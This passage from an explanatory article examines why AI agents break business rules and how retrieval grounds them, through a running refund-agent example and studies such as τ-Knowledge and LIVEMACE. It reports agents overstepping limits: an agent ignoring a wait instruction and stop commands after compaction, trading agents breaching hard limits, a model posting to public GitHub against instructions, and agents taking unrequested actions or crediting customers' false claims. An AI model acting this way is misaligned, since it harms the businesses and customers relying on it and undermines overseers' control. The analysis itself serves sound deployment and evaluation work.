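According to the TechRadar article, the main inbox was so much larger than the practice one that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary omitted the instruction to wait. The writer works for Kore.ai, which sells agent software to large companies, and argues in the article that consumer tools are the wrong choice for such companies. The explanation fits the sequence of events, since the agent behaved well until it had far more text to process. But the article doesn't include a log showing what the summary contained, which would settle the matter.

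Two details leave room for other explanations. The agent claimed to remember the instruction, which could mean that the text was still in its context and it broke a rule it could read. But the claim may not be evidence of this, because a question about an instruction often reveals what the instruction was, and models tend to agree with the person asking. Compaction of old text also doesn't by itself explain why the agent ignored new commands to stop. The software may have held incoming messages until the agent finished its turn, so the model did not read them in time.

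The case also shows how tests can miss failures caused by compaction. The agent behaved well for weeks on the practice inbox, but that inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction. A shop that tests its refund agent on five-message conversations has the same problem. It could extend some test conversations past the compaction limit, and have the harness add the full refund policy again after every summary instead of relying on the summary to preserve it.

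### Rules that conflict

Suppose the shop's prompt includes both the $50 rule and the line "resolve every complaint in a single conversation". The agent can follow both for a $20 refund, but it can't for the $80 headphones unless a member of staff approves the refund straight away. Whichever rule the agent follows, a test for the other will record a violation.

Such clashes become more likely as a prompt grows, because the number of pairs of rules grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs and 40 rules form 780. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, a paper from IBM, introduces a score for the tension between instructions and reports that it helped explain why compliance fell as the number of instructions per prompt rose to ten.

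*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* found that failures on different rules were almost independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067. The small correlation that remained came from rules that depended on the same feature of the text, such as its sentence count. This appears to contradict the IBM work, but the experiment used software to remove combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy, which made up about 32% of combinations at four rules and about 98% at twelve. The experiment therefore shows that compliance falls as rules are added even without contradictions, while the IBM work shows that conflicts reduce compliance further when nobody has removed them.

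Those rejection rates come from artificial rules about letters and sentence lengths, and a sensibly written refund policy will contain far fewer contradictions. Still, different departments often write different parts of a prompt, and a contradiction may go unnoticed until a particular order triggers both rules. The shop can fix the headphones case by stating which rule takes priority: "resolve complaints in a single conversation unless a refund needs approval".

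An honest customer can also make a request that conflicts with the policy. If someone writes "please just refund me now, I don't want to be transferred again," the agent has to disappoint them to follow the $50 rule. Guo and colleagues showed that training on the ranking of instructions reduces this kind of failure but doesn't eliminate it.

### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

An agent's task can work against a rule. If the shop tells its agent to keep customers satisfied, the agent has more reason to pay immediately instead of requesting approval. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this tendency if the grader rewarded completed tasks without checking how the agent completed them.

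In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US shares with simulated money, at live market prices, for about 30 days in April and May 2026. In one version of the test, the agents received a ranked set of rules, with hard limits, such as a maximum level of borrowing, above softer preferences. Every four hours, each agent had to state which rules it had checked before deciding on its trades. A program then checked the decisions. The pass rate for the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

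The decision records suggest that agents often break limits because of arithmetic errors rather than greed. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max repeatedly broke a limit on how much of the portfolio an agent could put into a single asset. In many of these cases, the agent had considered the rule but had wrongly combined its existing holdings, its new order and the change in price. The equivalent mistake in a shop would be to approve a $30 refund under a $50-per-order limit after forgetting that the customer had already received $40 on the same order.

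Breaking the rules didn't clearly raise returns, either. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7% to 5.8%, although their hard-rule pass rates were 68% and 88%, respectively. A shop that judged two refund agents only by outcomes, such as customer satisfaction, could easily miss an equally large difference in how often they followed the rules. DeepSeek's compliance was also less reliable than it appeared, because many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking of the rules and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio.

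Goal pressure could still be a cause. To measure its effect, researchers would have to run the same decisions with a weaker profit goal, or none, and see whether violations fell. Zhao and colleagues compared models and agent designs instead. Their results do show that a violation in pursuit of a goal doesn't prove the agent put the goal above the rule. The remedy also depends on the cause. A stronger warning in the prompt might help an agent that disregards the limit, but an agent that adds up the numbers wrongly needs a calculator, or a tool that returns the total already refunded.

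The same caution applies to a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a model designed for long-running tasks posted to public GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against its instructions. The violation alone doesn't show whether the model disregarded the instruction in order to finish the job, lost track of it or judged that it didn't apply. For the company concerned, though, the type of action matters as much as the cause. A shop can absorb a mistaken $80 payment, but deleting a public post doesn't remove copies other people may have made.

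### Small rates over many actions

A violation rate that looks small for one action becomes large over many. If each action has a probability p of breaking a rule, and actions are independent, then the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent violated a constraint in 0.5% of its actions, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of at least one violation over 200 actions would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for lower rates and other numbers of actions.

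| Violation rate per action | 20 actions | 200 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |

Real violation rates on hard tasks can be higher than the invented one. In the July results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 averaged 49 tool calls and 0.66 violations per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 calls and 0.55 violations. That is roughly 1.3 violations per 100 calls for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5 broke more rules per task partly because it made more calls. AutomationBench tasks are deliberately full of traps, so an agent that handles routine refunds should do better. A Carnegie Mellon team found that agents given rules only in the prompt broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test.

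The calculation assumes that violations are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a faulty edit to the prompt makes the agent break the rule in all 200 of its actions on one day out of 200, and that it never breaks the rule otherwise. The average rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one violation on a given day falls from 63% to 0.5%. The expected number of violations is one per day in both cases, so a shop can use the average rate to estimate its losses. To plan for a bad day, it needs to know whether violations happen separately or all at once.

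If newer models comply far better, as claimed, the table shows how much the risk falls. Cutting the violation rate per action from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the risk over 200 actions from 18% to 2%. But if the shop then gives the agent ten times as much work, the risk goes back to 18%. Keeping the risk over 200 actions below 1% requires a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per action, and confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of test actions.

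### Errors in the tests

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) cites earlier work that found flawed and ambiguous tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline. In a flawed task, the expected result might contradict the written policy, so an agent that correctly refuses a refund would fail. A later version, τ³-bench, fixed a number of these tasks.

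Such errors distort results most when agents rarely fail. Suppose 4% of the tasks in a test have the wrong expected result, so that correct behaviour counts as a failure and a mistake counts as a success. An agent that really fails 1% of the time will appear to fail 4.9% of the time. If a new model cuts the real failure rate to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 4.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks small. Flawed tasks also produce the same failure on every trial, so some of the clustering in GPT-4o's 2024 scores on τ-bench may reflect flawed tasks rather than the agent's decisions.

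Koren and colleagues used language models to rate how well each task's expected behaviour matched the policy, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 5.28 and GPT-5.4 gave 3.80, scores similar to those for tasks that much weaker models had generated. The raters may have marked the airline tasks down because their descriptions of expected behaviour usually give only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and omit the steps before it. The scores therefore don't mean that half the tasks are wrong. The ratings also matched a human annotator's imperfectly, with moderate to strong agreement on a separate sample of 50 tasks.

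Other errors make agents look better than they are. Kutomanov describes an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a language model judged that 65.7% of answers followed all of them, while a program that checked each instruction found that only 21.3% did. Testing only one wording of each task can also inflate a model's score. In another study from the same review, models got credit only if they also solved close variants of a task, such as a paraphrase or a version with distracting text added. Even the score of the most robust model, GPT-5, fell by 18.3%. If a shop's agent passes a test in which a customer asks for "a refund of $80", the staff should also try "can I get my money back for the headphones", where the agent has to look up the amount before it can tell that the $50 rule applies.

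## How retrieval brings company records into an agent's decisions

To apply the $50 rule, the agent needs the price from the order record. If the shop keeps its refund policy in a knowledge base, the agent also needs the text of the rule. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds both to the context window.

Before any requests come in, the company approves sources, splits them into passages and builds an index. When a request arrives, the software or the model writes a query. Software then ranks the passages, filters out the ones it shouldn't use and adds the best of the rest to the context window, so the model can use them to answer or act.

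### Customer facts, company rules and tool descriptions

An agent may need to look up three kinds of information. Facts about the customer, such as the $80 price and the delivery date, are in a live database. Rules, such as the approval threshold, are in policy documents. Tool descriptions can be in the prompt, as in Codex, but a company with many tools can keep some of the descriptions in the knowledge base for the agent to find.

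*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank where agents need all three. The agent starts with 14 tools and a knowledge base of 698 documents. Another 51 tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to find their names and arguments there before it can call them. In one task, a customer who has lost their wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card, combined with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that checked only the account would probably freeze the card as asked, and one that read only the rules wouldn't know whether they applied to this customer.

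When an agent looks up an order by its number, the database returns that order or an error. A document search instead scores passages by how well they match the query and returns the best matches, even if they are poor, so the agent can get ten irrelevant passages with no error message.

A retrieved policy also needs more interpretation than an order record. The record describes one order as it stands now, while the policy covers a class of orders, so the model still has to decide whether that order belongs to the class, for example whether headphones that "arrived broken" count as "defective on delivery".

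Order records can change within seconds. If a colleague refunds $40 after the agent has looked up the order, the agent's figure for earlier refunds is wrong, so the refund tool should read the total again just before it pays. The shop can index its policies in advance because they change much less often, but it shouldn't index order records, because the index would show each order as it was when it was copied. Even a live lookup can return errors that are already in the company's systems. If a courier marks the wrong parcel as delivered, the agent will treat the mistake as fact.

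### Preparing the documents

The shop's refund policy, shipping terms and help articles belong in the knowledge base. Drafts, old staff chats and customer reviews don't, because a search for "refund approval" could return an employee's guess about the rule as easily as the rule itself.

Approved documents can still contradict each other. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from a structured database that listed each fee and limit of the bank's products as a separate value. Language models then wrote the articles from these values, and when a value changed, the researchers regenerated the affected articles. A shop could similarly store its $50 threshold once and use it to produce both the staff manual and the public help page. Someone would still have to check the generated text, since a model can miscopy a number.

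Long documents need splitting, because a 40-page manual would fill the context window with irrelevant text about shipping and gift cards. But a split can separate a rule from its conditions. For example, "refunds above $50 need staff approval" might be in one passage and "add any earlier refunds on the same order" in the next. An agent that receives only the first passage may pay two $40 refunds on the same order without asking anyone. Splitting at headings and letting neighbouring passages overlap both help. In the simulated bank, the documents averaged 279 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a search could return whole documents.

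The index makes the passages searchable. For keyword search, it lists the passages that contain each word. For embedding search, it stores a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. It should also store the document's name, version, dates and permitted readers, since the filters need them. When someone edits the policy, the software has to index it again, or searches will keep returning the old text.

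### Keyword ranking with BM25

The simplest query is the customer's own message, but a search for "My headphones came broken and I'm really annoyed" may miss the refund policy because the message doesn't contain the word "refund". A model given the conversation can write a better query, such as "refund approval threshold".

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking passages by the query words they contain. A passage's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

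IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg)),

where f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average length. The settings k₁ and b control how quickly repetition stops counting and how much the formula penalises long passages. Typical values are 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

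IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 passages, of which 200 contain "refund" and 10 contain "headphones". The IDF is 1.38 for "refund" and 4.55 for "headphones". The agent searches for "refund headphones" with k₁ set to 1.5. A refund policy of average length that contains "refund" ten times but not "headphones" scores 1.38 × 10 / 11.5, or about 1.20. A product page of the same length that contains "headphones" once but not "refund" scores 4.55 × 1 / 2.5, or about 1.82.

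The product page scores higher than the policy, although it contains nothing about refunds. Repeating "refund" in the policy wouldn't help, because the fraction never reaches 1, so the policy's score stays below 1.38. The agent would do better to leave "headphones" out of the query. The preference for rare words is useful when the agent searches for a model number or an error code, which must match exactly.

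### Embedding search and the outdated policy

Keyword search can't tell that "money back" and "refund" mean nearly the same thing. Embedding search often can. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search software compares the query's vector q with each passage's vector d using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

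cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the customer's question has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The shop's old refund policy, which required approval only above $100, is at (0.8, 0.6). The current policy, with the $50 threshold, is at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1:

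- Old policy: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Current policy: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

The old policy ranks first. If the software gives the agent only the top result, the agent will pay the $80 without approval, correctly following the text it read.

The old policy might score higher because it uses the term "money back", as customers do, while the new one uses "reimbursement". The formula doesn't consider whether a policy is still in force. A better embedding model wouldn't solve this, since two versions of a policy that differ in one number are about the same thing and should have similar vectors.

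A date or version filter solves this problem. The shop stores each policy's start and end dates, and the software excludes passages from policies that are not currently in effect. The current policy then ranks first with its score of 0.80. The filter should run before the software cuts the list to its top results. Otherwise, ten old versions could fill the top ten places and the filter would remove them all, leaving the agent with no policy.

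The shop also has to decide which date determines the policy version. If customers keep the terms that applied when they bought the item, the filter has to use the purchase date, so the agent must look up the order before it searches for the policy. A filter that always selects the newest version would then give some customers the wrong terms.

### What makes business data verified

A shop can reasonably call a record verified if it knows who checked it and for what period the check is valid. That requires at least four pieces of information, shown here for the refund policy.

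| Requirement | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Nobody has the job of correcting a mistake |
| Version | Version 7, in force since 1 March | The search can return the $100 rule |
| Expiry date | 1 March next year, unless the owner renews it | An abandoned policy looks current |
| Access | Support staff and the refund agent | The search can return text to people who shouldn't see it |

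If the owner forgets to renew the policy before it expires, the filter removes it and the agent has to send every refund to staff. This is inconvenient, but staff will notice it the same day, whereas an agent that follows an outdated policy may pay the wrong customers for months. Reminding the owner a few weeks before the expiry date would prevent most of these lapses.

An agent should retrieve only the records that the person it is serving is allowed to see. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend using the company's existing access system to limit each query to the user's permissions when the search runs, and filtering the results before they reach the context window. If a customer can't open a record in the shop's app, the agent working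 for that customer shouldn't be able to open it either. Telling the model in the prompt to keep a record private is weaker protection, because the model has already read the record and a persistent user may persuade the model to reveal it.

This advice fits order histories and account details well, but it is harder to apply to internal procedures. The simulated bank's knowledge base includes steps for checking a customer's identity and rules for closing accounts. The agent needs these documents to do its job, though customers can't normally read them. A shop could limit its refund agent's access to the refund procedures and the personal records of the customer in the conversation. The shop should still expect that anything in the context window might end up in a reply.

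A verified record can still be wrong. The owner can approve a policy that lists $500 instead of $50, and the policy will pass every filter.

### Answering or acting with a reference

Developers also have to choose how many of the ranked and filtered passages to give the model. In the simulated bank, each search returned ten documents, about 2,800 tokens or 1.4% of the whole knowledge base. Shi and colleagues tried other numbers of documents and found no significant improvement. The whole knowledge base, at about 195,000 tokens, fits in some models' context windows, but agents that received all of it did worse than agents that searched.

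Each retrieved passage should come with its document name, version and section so that the model can cite it. Farm Credit Canada, a lender to farmers, says its Root assistant cites sources so that users can verify the answers. A refund agent can similarly include the order number and policy version in the refund call. An auditor can then see which rule the agent relied on.

Software can confirm that the cited policy exists, is in force and was among the results the agent received in this conversation, which would catch an invented source. It can't easily confirm that the cited passage justifies the refund, so it may miss cases where the agent cites the correct policy but misreads it. The reference makes that mistake quicker to find if someone reads the passage.

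### One search or several

In the simplest form of RAG, software runs one search for each customer message and the model answers from the results. This is fast, and a shop can easily test it by checking which passages each question retrieves. It works for questions like "how long do I have to return an item?", where one passage contains the answer.

Many requests need more than one passage. The article on damaged goods might allow refunds "subject to the approval policy", and the agent learns that it needs to search for that policy only after reading the article. With repeated search, the model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Tasks in the simulated bank required an average of 18.6 documents, so a single search that returned ten could not have been enough for a typical task.

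The agents in that experiment could search as often as they liked. They averaged about 10 searches per task with embeddings and 11.4 with BM25. Agents that instead worked with the documents as files on a command line averaged 14.5 searches with grep, a program that finds lines containing given text. Shi and colleagues suggest that agents make up for weaker search tools by searching more, which may explain why embeddings and BM25 led to almost the same average success rate. It doesn't explain the command-line agents as well, because they searched most and also succeeded slightly more often. A grep search may return only single lines, so an agent may need more steps to read the same material.

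The number of searches also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 made 8.7 search calls per task on average, while GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, made 18.5. Both models are now several versions old. Extra searches make customers wait, and a typical turn took 6.6 seconds longer with command-line search than with embedding search.

Repeated searches also fill the context window. When a conversation exceeded the limit, the researchers' software deleted the oldest quarter of the search results and left a note in each gap saying that the agent could run the query again. This happened only with GPT-5.2, in 1% to 3% of its runs. Such notes are a sensible precaution for any harness that shortens its history, since the agent can use them to find what was deleted.

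A shop could have software automatically look up the order and fetch the current refund policy whenever a customer mentions a refund, then let the agent search further if it needs to. The most important records would then be in the context window even if the model didn't search for them. Shi and colleagues expect the choice of search method to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches, though they didn't test such limits.

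### AgPal Chat

Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, the federal farm department, runs a RAG chatbot called AgPal Chat on its AgPal website, where farmers look for public funding, programmes and services. Steve Rennie, the director responsible, told Rutkowska, a researcher at the government-learning platform Apolitical, that his team won a public-service competition with the idea in spring 2023 and launched the chatbot in spring 2024. It was designed when RAG chatbots were new to the Canadian government. The department lists it among its 2024–2025 service changes.

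Fan and Moraes, who worked on the chatbot, describe a single retrieval step before each answer. Software uses the conversation so far to find relevant records, then gives the model both the conversation and the records. Searching with the conversation helps with follow-up questions. If a farmer on Prince Edward Island has asked about funding and then writes "what about potatoes?", the second message alone would make a poor query. The team wrote its own retrieval code instead of using a ready-made library to get the flexibility it needed.

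Much of the work was done before the chatbot existed. Rennie said the team chose generative AI partly because AgPal already had a well-maintained data set with good descriptive labels. Fan and Moraes also credit years of data management. They advise other teams to check that their data are valid, complete, accurate and up to date, to make named people responsible for the data, and to log questions and answers and review them regularly.

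Rennie reported extensive testing before the launch and high user satisfaction after it. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, since a farmer who never hears about a suitable grant has no reason to complain. If AgPal Chat retrieves an outdated programme, a farmer may waste an afternoon on an application, but the chatbot can't make a mistaken payment because it only provides information.

### When the records are silent

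Sometimes the knowledge base doesn't contain the answer. A customer might ask whether refurbished headphones have the same return period as new ones when no document mentions refurbished goods. The model was trained on many shops' return policies and can produce a plausible answer, such as 30 days. A shop that wants its agent to say "I don't know" in such cases therefore has to instruct it to do so.

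AgPal Chat's system prompt included a line telling the model not to answer questions "not related to data provided by the AgPal system". Fan and Moraes present it as a simplified example. It keeps the chatbot on the subject of farming, but a question about a farm grant is related to AgPal's data even when no record answers it. An instruction for the refund agent could deal with that case directly:

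> Answer questions about refunds and returns only from the order record and the search results. If they do not settle the question, search again in different words. If they still do not settle it, say that you cannot confirm the answer and hand the conversation to a member of staff.

The second search is there because an empty result can have several causes. The shop may have no rule on the subject, the query may have used the wrong words, or a filter may have removed an expired policy. The agent can't tell which cause applies from the results alone, but the search tool could report a matching policy that expired last week. Staff would then know to renew that policy instead of writing a new one.

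Like any written constraint, the instruction can fail. The shop can enforce part of it with software that sends the customer to staff whenever the filters leave no passages. That won't help when the search returns ten passages that are close to the subject but don't answer the question. A minimum similarity score won't reliably catch these either. The outdated refund policy scored 0.96, so a cut-off at 0.90 would have kept it and rejected the current one.

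Two of the 97 tasks in the simulated bank test whether agents avoid making things up when the information is absent. Agents with no access to the knowledge base scored about 2% overall, roughly the share of the total that those two tasks make up. An agent that declined every request could pass both, so a shop that tests its agent with a question about refurbished headphones should also ask about new ones, for which the policy does give a return period.

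## Where grounding in company records fails

An agent can fail because its search misses the record it needs or because it misapplies the right record. τ-Knowledge, a simulated bank that Shi and colleagues released in March 2026, tests searching and acting together. The researchers controlled which documents the agents could read, so they could estimate how many failures came from the search and how many came from how the agents used the results.

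### Finding a record and applying it

Each of the 97 tasks is a conversation with a simulated customer. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest requires 33 calls. A run passes only if the bank's database ends in the correct state, so one wrong or missing change fails the run.

The table shows single-trial success rates for GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and for the best model in each condition.

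| What the agent can read | GPT-5.2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| The whole knowledge base, in the prompt | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Whatever it finds by searching | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Only the documents the task requires | 32.7% | 39.7% |

Almost every run without documents failed, so the models couldn't pass using only what they had learned in training. Putting the whole knowledge base in the prompt removes the need to search but fills the context window with irrelevant documents, and GPT-5.2 did less than half as well this way as when it searched.

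Supplying only the required documents removes both the search and the irrelevant text. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked that these documents were enough to solve them. With every rule it needed in its context window, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still failed about 60% of its runs, compared with about 75% when it had to search. Perfect search would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of its failures, and perhaps fewer, because the choice of documents also gives hints. An agent that receives one policy on disputes and another on credit limits can guess that the two will interact.

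Shi and colleagues also measured what share of the required documents reached the context window during a run. With keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 59% of them and passed 17.8% of its runs, while GPT-5.2 retrieved 44% and passed 24.5%. Logging how often an agent retrieves the refund policy can help a shop evaluate its search tool, but a high rate doesn't mean the agent handles refunds correctly.

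The simulated customers caused few of the failures. Two annotators with customer service experience read 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the customer made a mistake that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding.

### A dispute and a credit limit

In one task, a customer asks to dispute a card transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects credit-limit increases while a dispute is pending. The rules for both requests are simple, but the agent has to find them in the knowledge base and notice that one action affects the other. Many agents followed the customer's order, opening the dispute first and then requesting an increase that the bank was certain to reject. According to Shi and colleagues, the agents should have resolved the dispute before requesting the increase.

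In another task, a customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Closing any account first would make the customer ineligible for the business account. Closing the checking account would leave only a 12-day-old account, and the bank requires 14 days of history before it opens new savings. The agent has to open both new accounts before it closes either old one, and explain why to a customer who thinks it more logical to close the old accounts first.

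Mistakes of this kind made up about 5% of failures. A shop has the same problem if its policy blocks refunds on orders with an open exchange and a customer asks for both a refund and an exchange. If the agent has just opened the exchange, retrieving the refund policy alone won't help.

Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches were more common, at about 23%. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and recommended several, although other kinds of account also had referral programmes. An agent that misidentifies the subject will search for the wrong documents, so a better index wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

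About 14.5% of failures involved products that affect each other. One customer wanted the highest interest on their savings. Some documents advertised a bonus rate for pairing a savings account with a credit card, and many agents recommended the pair, but another account's basic rate was higher than the first account's rate even with its bonus. The agents had relied on true statements from the records without comparing all the options.

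A further 4% came from agents believing the customer. In one task, the agent opens a dispute and the system shows it as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all their disputes and asks for the credits. Many agents applied the credits without checking the claim.

These percentages are rough because language models wrote the explanations of the failed runs and then sorted them into groups. The four groups also cover less than half of all failures.

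### Why the same tasks keep failing

GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% when it searched the documents with command-line tools. Its pass^4 in that set-up was 9.3%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, pass^4 would have been only 0.4% (0.255⁴), so the failures clustered on certain tasks, as GPT-4o's did on τ-bench.

GPT-5.2 also has the highest pass^4 of all the configurations that searched, 13.4%, but with embedding search, which gave it a slightly lower single-trial score of 24.7%. The agent ran each task four times and succeeded in 96 of 388 runs. It passed 13 tasks every time, but on the other 84 it succeeded in only 44 of 336 runs, or 13%. A real bank would need far more than four runs of each task to be sure that its agent could handle those 13 kinds of request on its own.

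The gap between 9.3% and 13.4% is four tasks out of 97, so it is weak evidence that embedding search makes an agent more consistent.

### Later scores

In a later update from Sierra, the company that developed the test, Shi and colleagues report results for 11 newer model variants. GPT-5.5 did best, with 37.4% on a single trial and a pass^4 of 20.6%. They describe the latter as more than double the 9.3% from GPT-5.2's command-line set-up, but it is about one and a half times the 13.4% from embedding search. The banking test remains much harder than the older τ-bench tests for shops, airlines and telecoms, on which the best models exceed 80%.

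In the post, the stronger agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results until the end. GPT-5.5 also wrote more precise queries and needed 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Some models performed the correct actions and then added others that the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. A refund agent might similarly cancel the rest of an order after refunding one damaged item.

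By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for the test with 51.3%, double the best published score nine months earlier. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind.

Some of that increase may come from changes in the test set-up. The original experiment gave each agent one search method at a time, but Sierra's later runs offered keyword search, embedding search and a command line together. Artificial Analysis does its own runs, and *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of whether agents can learn from feedback without retraining, used version 1.0.1 with keyword search only. Measuring how much the models themselves have improved would require running GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.8 Max with the same test version, search tools and simulated customer.

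### Written procedures as a substitute for search

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) used the same bank to test whether extra guidance helps an agent that can't find everything it needs. The study compared a plain agent with two others. One had three "skill files" in its prompt, about 4,600 tokens of text on when to search, how to structure a conversation and what to check before each banking operation. The other followed a state machine, code that moves the agent through fixed phases and limits the tools it can use in each. All three agents ran on five models, once with the required documents supplied and once with embedding search.

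Searching lowered the plain agent's score on every model. DeepSeek-v4-Pro fell from 46.2% to 21.1% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 52.7% to 14.7%. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the search accounts for nearly half of the failures, a much larger share than for Claude Opus 4.5 in the original experiment. The DeepSeek models used the supplied documents better, so a bad search could lower their scores further, and Lim and colleagues may have used a weaker search tool. A shop can find out whether the search is causing its agent's failures by rerunning the failed test conversations with the correct records supplied.

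Lim and colleagues measured the effect of the skill files by counting the tasks on which only one of the two agents succeeded. With the documents supplied, the agent with skill files won 36 of these tasks and the plain agent won 49. With search, the agent with skill files won 37 and the plain agent won 22. The share won by the agent with skill files rose from 42.4% to 62.7%, and a change that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if search quality had no effect (p = 0.016).

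The skill files seem to help by supplying procedures that the search misses. One file, for example, includes the rule that a credit limit can't be increased while a dispute is pending. Because the rule is already in the prompt, an agent can apply it even when its search returns only the credit-limit policy. When the agent has every required document, the files mostly repeat information and may distract it. In that condition, they lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 25.0% to 15.6%.

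This is fairly weak evidence that skill files are worth adding. They didn't significantly improve results on any single model, and the advantage under search was not quite significant by itself. Each agent attempted each task only once. The combined count uses the same 97 tasks for all five models, so the results are less independent than the statistical test assumes. Still, a shop risks little by keeping its few most important rules, such as the $50 threshold, in both the prompt and the knowledge base, as long as it updates both copies together.

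The skill files raised the share of database changes with the correct details in all ten combinations of model and search condition. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied, that share rose from 72% to 79%, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 46.2% to 48.4%. If errors were independent, an agent with 72% accuracy would complete a task with the median eight changes only about 7% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain tasks, which still fail when only one of several errors is corrected.

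The state machine significantly lowered task success on four of the five models when they had the documents, partly because the code sometimes misjudged the phase and withheld the right tools. It also didn't guarantee that the agent checked a customer's identity before changing an account. DeepSeek-v4-Pro skipped the check in 4.4% of tasks with the state machine and 4.3% without it. When Lim and colleagues instead blocked every change until the identity check had succeeded, none of 467 attempted changes went through early, and task success didn't fall.

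The results also depended on which model played the customer. The plain agent on Qwen3.5-Flash changed accounts before checking identity in 32.0% of tasks when a weak model played the customer, and in 10.4% when a stronger one did. This may be partly because the stronger model gave the customer's identifying details more readily. A shop that tests its agent only on simulated customers could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the agent makes this mistake with real ones.

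### Answers that go beyond the records

The simulated bank doesn't directly score what agents tell customers. An agent could quote the wrong annual fee and still pass if it made the correct changes to the database. Legal research tools are a better test of statements because a lawyer needs both a true answer and a source that supports it.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before they answer. They wrote more than 200 questions, registered the questions and their method in advance, and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had asserted that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

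The word "hallucination" usually means false information that a model presents as fact. Magesh and colleagues use a wider definition, which also covers a true statement with a source that doesn't support it. They call an answer incomplete if it fails to address the question or gives correct facts without a citation. These definitions apply as follows to the shop, where the current approval threshold is $50 and an old policy set it at $100.

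| The agent's answer | True? | Does the cited record support it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $50, citing the current policy | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Approval above $50, with no citation | Yes | No record cited | Incomplete |
| Approval above $50, citing the shipping terms | Yes | No | Hallucination |
| Approval above $100, citing the current policy | No | No | Hallucination |
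| Approval above $100, citing the old policy | No | Yes | Hallucination |

The last answer accurately reports what the source says, so the shop needs to fix its knowledge base. The answer above it contradicts the record, so the model made the mistake. A count of hallucinations alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about half as often as the Westlaw tool, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete.

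These rates change when only complete answers are counted. Based on the published figures, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for the Westlaw tool and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI. A complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was therefore about as likely to mislead a lawyer as one from Westlaw's tool. Likewise, a shop whose agent often declines to answer should calculate its error rate from only the questions it answers.

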